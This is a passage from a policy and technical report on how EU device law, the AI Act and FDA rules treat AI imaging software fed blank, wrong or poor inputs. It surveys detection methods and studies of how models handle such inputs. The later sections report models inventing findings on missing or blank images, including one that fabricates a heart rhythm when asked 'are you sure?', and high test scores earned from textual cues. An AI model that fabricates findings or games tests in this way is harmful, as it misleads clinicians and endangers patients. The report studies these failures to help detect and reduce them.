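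The questionnaire isn't law. It concerns the manufacturer's processes and sets no requirements for the product itself, as the trade summary *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices - Notified Bodies' Point of View* explains. A notified body can ask how a company decided what to do with blank images, but the questionnaire doesn't set the share of them that a gate must stop. A question about specifications is also more useful for the pneumonia program than for a text box, because the company can specify a frontal chest film of a certain size from certain machines. The specification for a typed request might just be "text, up to a maximum length", which a question about a nonexistent fracture would meet.

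### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, imposes its heaviest product requirements on AI systems it calls *high-risk*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. Under Article 6(1), an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires a third party to assess it. Most AI diagnostic software meets this condition because Rule 11 puts it in Class IIa or above, while Class I software generally does not.

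Four of the Act's provisions deal fairly directly with bad inputs.

Article 9 requires a risk management system much like the MDR's. Its definition of foreseeable misuse is wider than ISO 14971's because it includes misuse from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". That covers the knee film that an archive sends automatically, and would also cover an AI agent that forwards the wrong scan.

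Article 9 is untidily drafted, however. It requires the manufacturer to estimate the risks of misuse, but then calls for measures against the risks identified under intended use. A later paragraph refers to all the risks in the list, which presumably includes misuse. The MDR more clearly requires the manufacturer to control the risks of both intended use and misuse.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the datasets behind the system. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health. Because of the "or", a company could describe its training films without plainly stating which films the program accepts. A maker that rents a foundation model can at least specify the inputs on which it tested the finished device.

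Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from contact with people or other systems. This avoids some of the MDR's sorting problem, because it covers both a misfiled film and a failed network, whether they are classed as use errors or faults. But the Act doesn't define resilience. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which suggests that stopping safely would count. An engineer could also read resilience as the ability to keep working. On that reading, a language model that still writes a chest report after losing the chest film would be resilient, even though stopping would be safer.

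Article 26(4) applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital. To the extent that it controls the input data, the hospital must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. "Representative" makes sense for a large collection of films but hardly for one. "Relevant" is more useful, because neither a knee film nor a black rectangle is relevant to a chest program. A parent who uses a phone app at home has no such duty, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer.

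Article 26 also requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure that they use high-risk systems according to the instructions, which could affect doctors more. Read literally, this could bar a radiologist from knowingly running a ten-year-old's film through a program meant only for adults, a choice that the MDR mostly leaves to national law. Guidance could reduce the conflict, for instance by treating a documented clinical decision as compliant, but Article 26 itself makes no exception for off-label use.

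Article 14 of the Act also requires human oversight. The people who oversee the system must be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, and disregard that output. This may help when a result is visibly odd, but it helps less when the system produces a fluent report on an underexposed film.

The MDCG and the European AI Board explained how the MDR and the AI Act fit together in their guidance, MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025). OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) summarises the main point, which is that a manufacturer can put the AI Act's controls into its existing quality system, technical documentation and conformity assessment, as long as it fully meets the requirements of both laws. So the maker of the pneumonia program could write one risk file with one entry for black images. The file would also cover matters that the MDR addresses less directly,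 such as discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. The AI Act doesn't change a device's MDR class.

### The model's maker and the device's maker

Those duties fall on the company that puts the device on the market. If the device runs on someone else's foundation model, the AI Act sets separate, lighter rules for the model's provider, which have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, the provider must document the model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This information must include the types of input the model accepts, their format and their maximum size, but not necessarily how the model responds to a particular input, such as a black image.

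Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act says may pose *systemic risk*. These providers must evaluate their models, test them adversarially and reduce large-scale risks. A false report for one patient isn't a systemic risk, and Article 55 doesn't require anyone to test a model on chest X-rays. The Act also doesn't make the provider of a general-purpose model responsible for the safety of every medical product built on it.

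Article 25 requires a supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. The agreement could let the maker of the pneumonia device ask for results on missing images, or for notice before the model changes. That would be much stronger than anything a US device maker can demand under the FDA's draft guidance.

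The duty assumes that the two companies have an agreement, but a model provider may prohibit medical device use in its terms. Article 25 also covers a hospital that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The hospital then takes on the provider's obligations. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital can then be left to meet its obligations with little of this information.

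### Will the AI Act's rules reach devices?

In July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management. There is not yet an agreed European standard for how resilient these AI systems must be.

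A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a device before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A narrow X-ray program might stay exempt for years, but a device built on a foundation model may lose the exemption sooner if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to reduce duplication by specifying, by August 2027, where device law and similar product laws already give equal or better protection than the AI Act. The Commission can then limit the matching requirements of the AI Act. Articles 9, 13 and 15 are eligible, but the hospital's duty over input data in Article 26 is not. A sensible result would be to drop the second risk management system, which duplicates much of Annex I, and keep the more specific rules on input data.

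The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan published in December to simplify the device rules, goes further. It would move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Articles 9, 13, 15 and 26, like almost all of the Act's requirements, do not apply directly to Section B products. They bind manufacturers only as far as lawmakers write them into the product law. The proposal would also lower the class of some software, and software that moved into Class I would no longer need a notified body.

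The Omnibus did this for machinery. The Commission must write the Act's product requirements into machinery law, including those on risk management, instructions and resilience, but the list doesn't include Article 25 or 26. If lawmakers followed the same pattern for medical devices, a manufacturer would still have to specify its device's inputs, but a hospital would have no AI Act duty to check that those inputs are relevant, and a model supplier would have no duty to help the manufacturer.

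MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), published on the day of the political agreement in May, complained that industrial AI had won an exemption after German pressure while medical devices had not. The trade association wanted a single route to compliance through device law, and argued the following month that this would avoid overlapping obligations and still maintain high standards (MedTech Europe, 2026). Speakers at a regulatory conference in Barcelona also called for a more streamlined framework, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. MedTech Europe's complaint about duplication is fair for risk management, where two laws now require nearly the same file, but much weaker for input data, where Annex I has no real equivalent of the deployer's duty.

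The Omnibus's own recitals support keeping the AI Act's requirements. They state that the Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, and so complements device law without duplicating it. The practical benefit for patients is that more than one party is responsible. A manufacturer can't see every film a hospital sends, so a rule that binds only the manufacturer does little for a patient whose film went to the wrong program. Article 26 doesn't apply to consumers who use an app at home, so it matters more to them whether a notified body still examines the app before it goes on sale.

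The reform of the MDR has kept the question open, although the law firm Taylor Wessing called it "settled" after the May agreement because devices stayed in Section A. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported that the committee largely retained the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

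The member states adopted their negotiating position on 8 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomed parts of it but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements would leave gaps. The association represents German testing companies, some of which earn money as notified bodies, so it has an interest in more testing. Its alternative, lighter and cheaper checks only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, is still worth considering. Parliament and the member states must agree on a final text before any of this becomes law.

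### Europe and the United States compared

| | United States | EU: device law | EU: AI Act, from August 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must specify the inputs? | The manufacturer, through directions for safe use and any special controls | The manufacturer, through the intended purpose, limitations and IT requirements | The manufacturer, with input specifications "when appropriate" |
| Who must check them? | No general duty; special controls may require a check for one device type | No named duty, but the manufacturer must reduce foreseeable risks as far as possible | The hospital, for relevance, where it controls the data |
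| What binds? | The statute, the quality and labelling regulations, and special controls | Annex I and Rule 11, but not the MDCG's guidance or the questionnaire | The Act itself, unless the MDR reform removes devices from its direct scope |

The FDA can attach a precise condition to a single type of device, which gives it one advantage over European regulators. The nearest European tool is a *common specification*, a set of technical requirements that the Commission can adopt under the MDR. Manufacturers must follow it or show that their own solution is at least as safe. The Commission has adopted common specifications for products such as coloured contact lenses, and could adopt one requiring image-reading software to give no finding when it has no image.

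## How well can software detect an input it was not built for?

A rule that software must reject bad inputs is only useful if the software can detect them, and some are much easier to detect than others. One line of code can detect a completely black image, and the date of birth in the file identifies most children. A misfiled knee image is harder to detect because its label may be wrong, in which case the software has to rely on the image itself. Researchers have developed dozens of methods for this. Most score how unusual each image is, and the manufacturer chooses the threshold at which the device rejects it.

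### How the main methods work

The simplest method uses the classifier's own confidence. If the network produces raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on, one per class, the *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of the shares it calculates from them:

max softmax = largest value of e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

The device might reject any image whose top share is below 80%. A knee film that the program rates 88% likely to show pneumonia would pass. A difficult chest film with a top share of 60% would be rejected, which may matter little because the program's answer was doubtful anyway.

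The *energy score* also uses the overall size of the raw scores, which the softmax ignores:

energy = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

Raw scores of 12 and 10 give an energy of −12.1, while −8 and −10 give 7.9, and the device rejects images with high energy. This would work well if knee images reliably got low raw scores, but ordinary training does not ensure that.

Distance methods use an earlier stage of the calculation. Before the network produces its raw scores, it reduces the image to a list of numbers, often several hundred, called *features*. The developer runs the training films through the network and records the average of each feature (together, μ) and how the features vary together (the covariance matrix, S). For a new image with features x, the *Mahalanobis distance* is:

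D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose each film has only two features, unrelated to each other. The training films average 10 on the first, with a standard deviation of 1, and 50 on the second, with a standard deviation of 10. A new film with values of 13 and 60 is three standard deviations from the first average and one from the second, so its distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. The second gap is larger in raw units but adds less to the distance because the training films vary more on that feature. A simpler alternative is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the new film's features and the training average.

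Density methods estimate how probable an image is, given the training data. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) does this with a *normalizing flow*, a network that converts each input x, by reversible steps, into numbers z that follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The probability of x then follows from the probability of z:

ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det(dz/dx)|

The last term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the data around x. The device rejects images with a low p(x).

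Reconstruction methods use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The score is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. An autoencoder trained only on chest images should rebuild a knee badly, giving a high score. But a black image contains almost nothing to rebuild, so it may get a low score and pass.

A manufacturer can also train a separate classifier to identify the body part, scan type or image quality, as IDx-DR's quality check does for retinal photographs. This is usually the best choice for bad inputs the manufacturer expects. However, a classifier trained only on chests, knees and hands must assign a photograph of a cat to one of them, unless its developer adds an "other" class and collects enough varied examples to train it.

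The table shows what each method would probably do with the bad inputs to the pneumonia program. A particular device could do better or worse.

| Method | Underexposed adult film | Child's film | Knee film | Black image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | Catches some | Mostly misses | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Energy | Catches some | Mostly misses | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Mahalanobis distance or density | Catches some | Catches some | Usually catches | Usually catches |
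| Reconstruction error | Catches some | Mostly misses | Often catches | May miss |
| Separate classifier | Catches, if trained on quality | Catches many, if trained on age | Catches, if trained on body parts | Catches, if trained on blanks |
| Ordinary code | Catches extreme cases by brightness | Catches, if the file has a date of birth | Catches only if the file's label is right | Catches |

### Choosing a threshold

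Suppose a hospital sends the program 10,000 films, of which 100 are invalid. The program's input check catches 95% of the invalid films and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. It rejects 95 invalid films and 495 valid ones, so only 16% of its 590 rejections are correct. The other 5 invalid films get through.

The gate looks poor because valid films outnumber invalid ones by 99 to 1. If 1,000 of the 10,000 films were invalid, the same gate would stop 950 invalid films and 450 valid ones, and 68% of its rejections would be correct. A manufacturer that tests its gate on equal numbers of valid and invalid images, as researchers often do, will see a much higher share of correct rejections than its customers will.

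A less strict threshold might catch only 80% of the invalid films but wrongly reject just 1% of the valid ones. The gate would stop 80 invalid films and 99 valid ones, so 45% of its rejections would be correct, but 20 invalid films would get through. The better setting depends on what happens next. If a radiologist reads every film anyway, a wrongly rejected film does little harm. But if five out of six warnings are false, as at the stricter setting, staff may start to ignore them.

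### How detectors perform on medical images

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. They trained one network to identify dividing cells in tumour tissue, another to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and a third to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. They then added images the networks weren't built for. For the third network, "near" out-of-distribution images included brain scans showing strokes or tumours, and "far" ones showed the heart or abdomen. The near images are more dangerous because people are also less likely to notice that anything is wrong.

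On near images, the maximum softmax method had an average AUC of 0.53 and the energy score had 0.49, so both performed about as well as chance. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.79 using features from one late layer of the network, and a version that combined distances from many layers reached 0.96. With thresholds that accepted 95% of valid images, the softmax and energy methods each wrongly accepted about 92% of the near images, compared with 51% for the single-layer distance and 12% for the many-layer version.

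The confidence methods failed because the networks often assigned higher confidence to foreign images than to valid ones. When the surgical network labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on valid images and 94% on images from robotic operations on pigs' kidneys. No confidence threshold can fix this, because raising the threshold rejects the valid images first.

The many-layer version's 0.96 also overstates how well it works, and Gutbrod and colleagues mark it as potentially misleading. The early layers of a network respond to edges and colours, so they easily detect a different scanner or tissue stain. The method did much worse when the tissue came from the same scanner and laboratory and only the type of tumour differed. A similar gate on the pneumonia program might reject good films from a new X-ray machine and accept a film from the old machine that shows a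 disease missing from the training data.

A detector can also miss anything that its network has learned to ignore. Training did not push the surgical network to record smoke in the background, because smoke rarely helps to identify an instrument. The many-layer method's AUC for detecting smoky images was therefore only 0.65. The same method might have done better with a network trained to identify organs, which smoke can hide. Developers also fitted the method's weights using examples of odd images, and weights that suit one kind of oddity may not suit another.

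The same detector can have very different error rates on different medical tasks. The detector in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) wrongly accepted about 38% of out-of-distribution images in a collection of bowel tissue, but 56% and 74% in two collections of skin images. Good results on everyday photographs are also weak evidence that a detector will work on medical images, because Gutbrod and colleagues found that confidence-based methods tended to do better on everyday photographs and feature-based methods on medical images.

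### The FDA laboratory's detector

Researchers at the FDA's device laboratory have built a detector for much the same problem that the pneumonia program had, described in Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. Statistical process control comes from manufacturing, where engineers use it to distinguish ordinary variation from a fault. The researchers first tried simple image statistics, such as average brightness and contrast, but these could not separate chest X-rays from other medical images.

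The method that worked had four steps:

1. Train a network to tell healthy from abnormal chest X-rays, using a public US collection of 112,120 images.
2. Calculate the average features of the training images.
3. Measure each training image's cosine similarity to that average, and find the mean and standard deviation of the results.
4. Flag any new image whose similarity is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

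The network needed no examples of invalid inputs. It flagged 98.4% of images that weren't chest X-rays, such as CT scans and bone X-rays, and accepted 99.1% of valid images. For children's chest X-rays, the figures fell to 85.4% and 85.1%. The table applies these rates, and two from Gutbrod and colleagues, to the hospital with 100 invalid films among 10,000.

| Detector and type of invalid image | Invalid images stopped | Valid images stopped | Rejections that are correct |
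| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Maximum softmax, near images | 8 | 495 | 2% |
| Mahalanobis distance (one layer), near images | 49 | 495 | 9% |
| FDA laboratory, images other than chest X-rays | 98 | 89 | 52% |
| FDA laboratory, children's chest X-rays | 85 | 1,475 | 5% |

The detector is good enough to screen out misfiled knee images, but reading the date of birth would be a much better way to check a patient's age.

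It isn't clear that the detector was responding to age. Zamzmi and colleagues also tested it on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, and it flagged 85.2% of them, almost the same share as for the children. The children's X-rays came from a different collection than the adult X-rays used for training, so the detector may have picked up differences in equipment or image processing. The researchers warn that a flag shows that something has changed but doesn't identify what changed.

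The researchers present the Spanish result as a success because the detector noticed a subtle change of source. For a manufacturer selling to that hospital, it would be a serious problem, because the gate would reject most of the films, including many good films of adults. In an earlier version of the study, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, the researchers trained the network on the Spanish films instead. It then caught 98.2% of images that weren't chest X-rays and correctly accepted 96.6% of valid ones. This suggests that a manufacturer could solve the problem by recalibrating its gate for each hospital, but the test results it gave the regulator would then come from a slightly different gate than the one in use.

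The choice of features also mattered. With features from an autoencoder, the laboratory's method caught 91.2% of images that weren't chest X-rays. On a second task, with the same kind of features, it caught only 1.4% of CT slices taken in the wrong orientation. It also rejected hardly any valid slices, so a company could have made it look excellent by reporting only false rejections.

### Watching the whole stream

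To detect data drift, the laboratory used a *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from day to day. If xᵢ is the average score on day i and μ₀ is the normal average, the running total for upward changes is:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

The allowance k, often half a standard deviation, stops ordinary variation from accumulating. A matching total tracks downward changes, and an alarm sounds when either total is more than a set distance from zero, commonly four standard deviations. If the daily average is one standard deviation too high every day, the upward total grows by half a standard deviation a day and sets off the alarm on the ninth day. A chart that flags only single days more than three standard deviations from normal would never flag this change.

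Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a clinic that receives 100 CT slices a day. After a month, they raised the share of slices in the wrong orientation from at most 1% to 3–5%. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detected the change within two days. In a similar simulation with children's X-rays, CUSUM also detected the change quickly but gave some false alarms beforehand.

CUSUM can also monitor a device's outputs. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software that looks for breast cancer, tracking the share of examinations the software called negative. A hospital can calculate this share without knowing who has cancer. The chart detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations after five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. The laboratory has released a free tool, DIDSR's *AIM-CU*, that calculates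 the settings from an acceptable rate of false alarms and estimates the delay in detecting a real change. According to its licence notice, using the tool confers no advantage in the FDA's regulatory decisions.

Hospitals can run such charts in practice. Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) monitored software that outlines organs for radiotherapy at a hospital in Eindhoven, as described in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*. In six months they found 93 outliers, 16 sudden shifts and one gradual drift, and somebody has to investigate each alarm.

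### When a model accepts almost anything

All these detectors compare an input with a known set of training data. The maker of a device built on a foundation model may not have that set, and *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) notes that such data are hard to trace. Even with full access, the comparison might not help. If a model was trained on millions of varied images, an image of a knee is not unusual, and neither is a request to describe pneumonia, but an image of a knee can't show pneumonia. The useful test is therefore whether the input supports an answer to the question.

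A manufacturer can still restrict which images the model accepts. Some vision-language models place pictures and text in the same feature space, so software can compare each image with the phrase "frontal chest X-ray" and with descriptions of other images. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic study of such methods with medical models and found that more detailed, layered descriptions improved detection. The manufacturer can thus define a valid image in words, without the original training data, but this check doesn't establish whether the image contains enough information to answer the doctor's question.

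#### Agreement between repeated answers

One way to test that is to ask the model the same question several times. If the image supports an answer, the replies should agree. *Semantic entropy* measures the disagreement in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each question 15 times, with settings that encouraged varied replies. The same model then grouped replies that meant the same thing. If P(C) is the share of replies in group C, the score is:

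entropy = −Σ P(C) log₁₀ P(C)

A question scores 0 if all 15 replies are identical and about 1.18 if all 15 differ. The researchers rejected questions that scored above 0.6 or, under a stricter threshold, above 0.3.

GPT-4o correctly answered 51.7% of 706 questions about medical images. With the stricter threshold, it answered only 334 of them but got 76.3% of those right. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% on all the questions to 68.3% on the 499 it still answered. (The study's abstract gives 63.8%, which doesn't match the study's own counts.) Each question cost about 72 cents and took around six seconds, which a radiology department could probably accept.

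These thresholds would hardly work for the pneumonia program, however, because a question with two possible answers can never score above 0.301. If the model answered "pneumonia" nine times and "no pneumonia" six times, the score would be 0.29, and the device would accept the answer even under the strict rule. The looser rule would never reject anything. A manufacturer would need a different threshold for each type of question, which is awkward when users can type any question.

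A model can also be consistently wrong. GPT-4.1's answers passed the strict threshold on 31 of 125 questions about what abnormality an image showed, and 28 of those 31 were wrong. Wienholt and colleagues used only questions with a known answer, so their results don't show what the method does with an invalid input. If the image is missing and the model writes "no acute findings" 15 times, the entropy is zero. The method in *VIHD* (2026) is meant to rely less on agreement alone. It interferes with the visual information inside the model as it answers and uses the results to adjust the entropy.

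#### Stated confidence and a second opinion

Asking the model how sure it is takes fewer resources. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered questions from existing tests so that nobody could answer them from the evidence. They hid part of the image, blurred or darkened it, or rewrote the question to require missing information. The table gives their results for 553 questions from science and technical subjects, including clinical medicine. About half of the questions were unanswerable. In the "verifier" rows, a second copy of the model checked the first one's answer and could replace it with "I don't know".

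| Model and method | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions on which it abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, asked to rate its confidence | 62.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5, with a verifier | 53.6% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to rate its confidence | 57.7% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a verifier | 38.2% | 82.9% |

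Simply asking for a confidence rating made both models abstain far more often and slightly reduced their accuracy. The verifier was much stricter, but with Claude it led to abstention on 65% of all questions, which must have included many that had an answer. Letting the two copies discuss the answer for up to three rounds didn't generally help. Newer models have replaced both models and may do better, but the maker of a chest X-ray gate faces the same trade-off when setting a threshold.

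The models also abstained more often when evidence was missing than when it was degraded or contradictory, in which case they tried to interpret it. This suggests the chest program would have more trouble with an underexposed film, or a request that contradicts the film, than with a missing film.

#### Training a model to abstain

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need to be trained to abstain, and that better prompts or extra verifiers won't be enough. A later paper, *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), trains vision-language models to abstain, tests them without any hint that abstention is allowed, and checks that the training hasn't damaged their ordinary visual skills. *Dr. No* (2026) instead adjusts features inside the model that relate to abstention.

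In part of its testing, *Dr. No* pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable twin. A model scores on *dual accuracy* only if it answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. This is a sensible measure for medical devices too, because a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. But both papers rely partly on UNK-VQA, a test built from altered everyday photographs and questions. Since the best detectors for everyday photographs often did badly on medical images, a manufacturer would have to repeat the tests on the type of medical image its device uses.

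#### Gates outside the model

A separate program can check the input before the foundation model receives it. Ordinary code is enough to catch a missing file or a black image, and it works however the doctor words the request. A narrow image classifier can catch an image of the wrong body part, such as a knee. Neither check requires knowing what data the foundation model was trained on.

A false premise is much harder to stop. To recognise that a doctor has asked about pneumonia on a clear X-ray, the gate has to read the X-ray, so it can be no better at this than it is at diagnosis. Harrison.ai compared its radiology model with general ones in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). On 1,053 questions about whether an X-ray was normal, its model was right 82.8% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 56.6%. Guessing would give 50%. The company set the questions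 itself, so its model's lead may be overstated, but even 82.8% is too low for a dependable gate.

A manufacturer might use a second language model to check the first. Garcia and colleagues, writing about models that evaluate other models, warn that the evaluator's errors carry over into the assessment and that it may favour answers from a model like itself. The second model therefore needs its own validation against human experts and further checks over time. The manufacturer would also have to justify two foundation models to the regulator instead of one.

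### What a regulator could reasonably demand

A regulator could demand near-perfect detection of missing files and uniformly black images, because ordinary code can find both. When a device's limits depend on something the file records, such as the patient's age, the regulator could expect the device to read that value before inferring it from the image.

For other bad inputs, the regulator could ask for separate results for each kind, measured at the finished device's threshold. A single pass mark would make little sense because a misfiled knee film is much easier to detect than an unfamiliar disease. The manufacturer should report how many valid films the gate rejects, including films from hospitals that took no part in development, and estimate what share of rejections will be correct at a realistic rate of bad inputs. It should also keep at least one kind of odd input out of tuning and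 use it only in the final test. If the device relies on a foundation model to abstain, the manufacturer should repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

No detector is guaranteed to catch a kind of input its maker never thought of. If an unfamiliar disease and a familiar one produce the same features, a detector that uses those features can't separate them at any threshold. The model can also be wrong about an input that passes the detector's check. For example, it may miss pneumonia on a sharp, properly labelled adult X-ray that meets every condition the manufacturer sets.

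## What do foundation models do with missing, poor or false inputs?

A foundation model that receives a black image, or a question about a finding that isn't there, can decline, ask for a better input or answer anyway. In tests from November 2026, the newest commercial models asked for another image when they got a blank one, at least when their instructions allowed it. They did much worse when an image looked right but didn't show what the question was about.

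### Missing and blank images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested models on 200 questions about images without attaching any images. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers counted a reply as a *mirage* if it described the nonexistent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of the kind evaluators often use, most models did it 90–100% of the time.

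The invented findings tended to be serious diseases. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart recording, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were both common replies, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common overall. The worked example of a risk file for the pneumonia program was based on the assumption that a black image would usually produce "no finding", but a program built on a model like Gemini 3 Pro might more often raise a false alarm.

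Foundation models differ greatly in how they handle missing or false inputs. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed chest X-rays or replaced them with random noise or a photograph of a cat. With no image, Google's Gemma 4 26B declined every question about whether a finding was present, and nearly all its refusals of the cat photograph mentioned that there was no chest. Mistral Small 4 still gave 86% of the correct answers it had given with the real X-rays, so it can hardly have been using them. When shown the noise or the cat, some models answered "no" to every question they didn't decline, which in a clinic would be a false all-clear. A vision-only system in the same test reported a finding for 84% of the cat displays, so a foundation model that can decline may be safer than a narrow program that doesn't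 screen its inputs.

The newest results are much better. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, by replacing 183 medical images with a plain grey rectangle and asking whether a finding was present. No model reported a finding, and each responded with a request for a better image.

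Part of that improvement may come from differences between the tests. Gurram and colleagues' instructions let the models ask for a better image, and the grey rectangle they sent gave the models something to object to. Asadi and colleagues sent no image and didn't indicate that the models could decline. But a manufacturer can easily copy the more favourable conditions by giving the model an explicit way to decline.

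A model may correctly report that an image is blank and later describe findings in it. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) records a conversation about a blank image that should have been an electrocardiogram. The model wrote that the image was completely white, but picked a multiple-choice answer anyway. When asked "are you sure?", it described an irregular heart rhythm that it could "now distinguish". It then described a second, incompatible tracing, acknowledged that the image was empty, and answered again. One conversation doesn't show how common this is, but a test that checked only the first reply to each blank image would have missed the invented findings.

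### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six widely used tests and calculated a *mirage score*, which is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 got 43.9% right without images and 65.5% right with them, so its mirage score was 67%. Random guessing would have got 20% right.

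Across four models and six tests, the average was 70–80%. The researchers state that on every test, every model gained more from the text than from the addition of images. Their own results don't quite support this, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

Some of this is harmless, because a good doctor told that a patient has a fever and a cough could also make a reasonable guess before seeing the X-ray. Other cues exist only because the question is part of a test. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of six medical test sets, lists an unusually specific answer option, a clue in the question, and text or marks on the image that point to the answer.

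Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on about 573,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the test, which would be no use with a real patient.

Tests vary in how much they depend on images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that removing the images from published cases sharply lowered six models' scores on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but left their scores on *JAMA* cases fairly stable. Scores can also be high because test questions have leaked into the training data. Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to a well-known programming test cut the scores of 51 models by 39.4% on average.

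One remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three models, which left 240 of the 1,042 questions in a microscopy test. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. That fall exaggerates the problem, because the filter also removes questions that a model could have answered from the image and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers recommend the filtered tests only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

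A high score on a public test therefore doesn't show that a device uses the image. If the maker of the pneumonia program offered such a score as evidence, a reviewer would want to know the program's score when the image is missing.

### The wrong image

Models from 2024 usually failed to detect when an image didn't match the patient's description. According to *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5 detected 35% of such mismatches, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1%. All three models are now several generations old.

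*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, asking each one with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (one chest X-ray in place of another, say) and an image from a different field. Ten models with downloadable weights answered as if the image supported the question for 45–88% of the bad inputs. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did so for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images of the same kind and 24% of images from another field. These rates are probably too high, because an AI judge scored the replies and people who checked its work disagreed with about 40% of the failures it flagged.

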